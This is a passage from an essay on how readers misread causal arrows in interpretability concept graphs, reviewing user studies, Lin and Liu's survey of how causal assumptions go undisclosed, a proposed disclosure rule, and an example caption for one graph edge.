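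Most of the extra loss came from cases where counsellors overrode the model. That breakdown is harder to interpret, because seeing the explanation may have affected which cases they overrode. There were only six centres, so a peculiarity of one centre could also have influenced the results.

The counsellors probably read "college education raises the risk" as a claim about graduates, found it absurd, and lost trust in a prediction that was often right. Wan and colleagues had warned in 2022 that people easily mistake an explanation of an algorithm for an explanation of the real world. But they never asked what the counsellors thought the features meant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a short list of features can make decisions worse, but weaker evidence that a causal misreading was the reason.

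### How far these readers can stand in for readers of concept graphs

None of these experiments included a concept graph. In a broader comparison, *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) used twelve forms of explanation with 32 people who had no technical training. These included lists of important features, similar examples and decision trees, but no graph with named concepts and outputs as its nodes. Any conclusion drawn from these studies about how people read concept graphs is therefore an extrapolation.

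It is a reasonable one, because a concept graph combines the things that influenced people in these experiments. The graph has arrows or lines, summarises a great deal of data in one number, and uses familiar labels that make it easy for readers to rely on what they already believe. It also explains a model's behaviour in words that refer to the world. We can't tell from the separate experiments how strong the combined effect would be.

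Readers of concept graphs may also differ from the participants in these studies. Most participants were students, people recruited online or counsellors, while many readers of concept graphs are researchers who know what an ablation is. The evidence on expertise is mixed. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, people with more education gave slightly lower causal ratings when the variables had descriptive names, but slightly higher ones in a test that used unusual charts and labelled the variables with letters. The ten people Wang and colleagues interviewed in 2026 were all familiar with statistical graphs, but they still explained away patterns they did not expect.

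Researchers could test how people read the arrows with a fairly simple experiment. They could take a small classifier whose workings they know and draw its graph with stripes, grass and zebra as the nodes. Half the readers would see arrows and half would see plain lines, and some in each group would also see a caption. Everyone would then say whether the zebra score would fall if someone switched off the grass activation, and whether a real zebra would stop being a zebra if it walked off the grass. Both questions have known answers, so the researchers could count mistakes about the network separately from mistakes about the world.

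### What interpretability papers state

A careful reader can only be as precise as the author has been. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers about the inner workings of networks state what their causal claims depend on. They picked ten, including well-known papers on circuits and sparse autoencoders, and one coder read each for four things:

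| What the coder looked for | Result in ten papers |
| --- | --- |
| Kind of claim in the abstract | 8 implied a causal claim; 2 made one openly without saying what would justify it |
| Statement of identification assumptions | None had a section for them; 6 discussed some; 4 stated none |
| A test that could refute the causal claim | None had a full test; 3 had a partial one |
| A validation score offered in place of the assumptions | 5 did this fully, 3 partly and 2 not at all |

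The last row contains their main complaint. A validation score might be the share of a model's behaviour that a circuit reproduces, or how much the output changes when someone patches an activation. The score records the result of the experiment but does not show that the proposed mechanism caused it. For example, a patch can work through a dormant route, or several circuits can score equally well. The two papers that separated scores from assumptions were both about how such methods fail, including Makelov and colleagues' paper on misleading patches.

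The ten papers were not a random sample, and the standard was strict. For example, Makelov and colleagues received only partial credit for testing, even though they built their whole paper around testing an assumption of activation patching. Six papers discussed some of their assumptions, so the absence of a special section doesn't mean the authors ignored the subject.

Lin and Liu then had two people independently code a set of 30 papers. They report how often the coders agreed, along with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

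κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

| Question | Agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kind of claim in the abstract | 80% | 0.56 |
| Statement of assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
| Test that could refute the claim | 77% | 0.52 |
| Score in place of assumptions | 77% | 0.43 |

Agreement on the statement of assumptions was 57%, not much better than the 42% or so expected by chance. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement supports their case, because clearly stated assumptions would have been easy to code, but an unclear coding rule would produce the same disagreement. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers offered a score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu settled the disagreements.

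A more serious limit is that the two coders worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not tell whether a paper had a section on identification assumptions. Lin and Liu nevertheless say that none of the 30 papers contains one, and call this their robust finding. The larger sample is useful evidence about what abstracts leave out, but the evidence about the main text is still the ten papers that a single coder read.

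### A rule for authors, and its precedents

Lin and Liu propose a five-part rule and want conferences to add it to their submission checklists. Critics and defenders of path analysis had already raised similar points, though no single author had combined them into this list.

| Lin and Liu's rule | Closest point in the debate over path analysis | Who made it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only about association | Many articles use causal phrases that their design does not support | Breckler |
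| Name the identification strategy, the reason for thinking the evidence determines the effect | Investigators should justify their variables, causal order and equations | Freedman |
| Number the assumptions in the main text and defend each one | A conclusion should take the form "If A then C" | Pearl |
| For each core assumption, test it, show what happens when it is relaxed, or say what would count against it | Investigators rarely check a revised diagram on new data | Breckler |
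| Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed | Other diagrams that fit equally well may lead to different conclusions | MacCallum and colleagues |

For a lottery that pays for schooling, the identification strategy would be to use the lottery as an instrument, and a core assumption would be that winning affects income only through schooling. Lin and Liu's own example is the circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small in 2023 for sentences in which one person gives something to another. Under the rule, Wang and colleagues would have had to state that they were assuming that the circuit contains every relevant route, that patching does not activate parallel routes, and that the difference between the two names' scores captures the behaviour. They would then have had to test the first two assumptions.

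It is much less clear whether such advice changes what authors do. MacCallum and colleagues reported much the same silence about equivalent models in 1993 as Breckler had in 1990, but three years was too soon to judge the effect of Breckler's complaint. Henley and colleagues still found equivalent models to be a common problem in 2006. That is discouraging, but it doesn't show how often authors disclosed equivalent models, because listing a model's rivals doesn't remove them. The surveys also cover different fields and count different things, so they can't establish a trend, but they give no sign that warnings in journals were enough.

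Lin and Liu take economics as their precedent instead, where authors routinely name an identification strategy and referees argue about it. They acknowledge that this hasn't ended the disputes. They also don't compare economics papers from before and after the custom took hold, so the precedent shows that a field can adopt it, but not how many false claims it prevents. A requirement on a conference checklist would at least be harder to ignore than advice in a journal article.

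The rule requires authors to say whether a claim is causal, but not whether it is about the network or the world, which readers of concept graphs also need to know. An author could follow all five parts of the rule in a paper on the network that predicts deaths from chest scans, and a doctor could still read the edge from "chest drain" to "death" as advice about treatment.

### A caption for one edge

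Much of this information can fit into a caption. Take the imagined feature called "stripes", which responded partly to stripes and partly to the savanna. Ablating it lowered the zebra score by 2.0 for a zebra on the savanna and by 1.2 for a zebra on concrete. With 900 photographs of the first kind and 100 of the second, the edge is (900 × 2.0 + 100 × 1.2) / 1,000 = 1.92. A researcher could draw an arrow from "stripes" to "zebra", write 1.92 on it and stop there. A fuller caption would read:

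> The arrow **stripes → zebra** is labeled 1.92, the average fall in the zebra score when one SAE feature is set to 0 and the later layers are allowed to respond. The average covers 1,000 zebra photographs, 900 on savanna (fall of 2.0) and 100 on concrete (fall of 1.2). A language model named the feature "stripes", but the same ablation lowered the zebra score by 0.8 on photographs of lions on the savanna, so the feature also responds to something else. These results do not rule out that an SAE trained with another random seed would divide the activations differently, or that other features compensate for the missing one. The number describes the network, not real zebras, and does not predict the effect of editing stripes out of a photograph.

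Each part prevents a particular misreading. Without the recipe, a reader could mistake 1.92 for a weight or a derivative. The dataset matters because the same network's edge would be 1.6 if half the zebras stood on concrete.

The sentence about lions casts doubt on the name "stripes". The author would do better to rename the node "stripes or savanna" than to keep the old name and explain the problem in a note, because many people will look only at the drawing.

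Joshi and colleagues propose stating the alternatives that the evidence does not exclude, which Lin and Liu's rule covers only indirectly. Stating that other features may compensate is especially useful, because it tells the reader that 1.92 may understate what the feature normally contributes.

The last two sentences address the confusion between model and world. They are more specific than a general reminder about correlation, which would also be wrong here because the edge measures a causal effect inside the network. Tešić and Hahn's results give some reason to expect that such a statement would help, but their participants didn't read a caption like this one.

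### The case against such rules

The most practical objection is the amount of work involved. For a graph with 30 concepts, ablating each one on 1,000 photographs takes 30,000 runs of the network, plus 1,000 normal runs for comparison. For a small image classifier, that takes little compute. Finding photographs that separate each concept from the ones it usually appears with takes far more human work, and some combinations may be very rare. Nobody could write a caption like this for every edge in an attribution graph with thousands of them.

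The recipe, the dataset, the dependence on one SAE and the statement that the claim is about the network apply to every edge, so the author can give them once under the graph. Only the special checks need a separate note, and the author could limit those checks to the few edges that support the paper's conclusions and label the rest "untested".

Extra information can clutter a graph even when it takes no extra work to obtain. People use graphs because they are quicker to take in than a page of text, and a long caption takes away some of that advantage. Standard warnings also become easy to skip. Lin and Liu accept that a required section could turn into boilerplate, and they want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from a completed checklist, which requires reviewers to have enough time and knowledge. A specific sentence such as "the same ablation on lions lowered the score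 by 0.8" is at least harder to copy from one paper to the next than "correlation does not imply causation".

Some researchers would also object that their graphs are only meant to suggest hypotheses. Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs this way, and Mazur and colleagues used such graphs to find interventions worth trying on an image generator. Fully defending every edge at that stage would waste effort, since most of the hypotheses will be dropped after the first experiment. Requiring such a defence could also discourage people from publishing early graphs that others would find useful.

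Lin and Liu answer the related objection that interpretability is engineering rather than causal science by exempting papers that avoid causal vocabulary. This leaves a large gap for concept graphs, because an author can remove "causes" and "drives" from the text and keep every arrowhead in the drawing. Heiser and Tversky's students needed no causal words to read arrows as an account of how a brake works. An author who has measured only co-occurrence can avoid implying causation by drawing plain lines, which takes no extra effort and adds no clutter.
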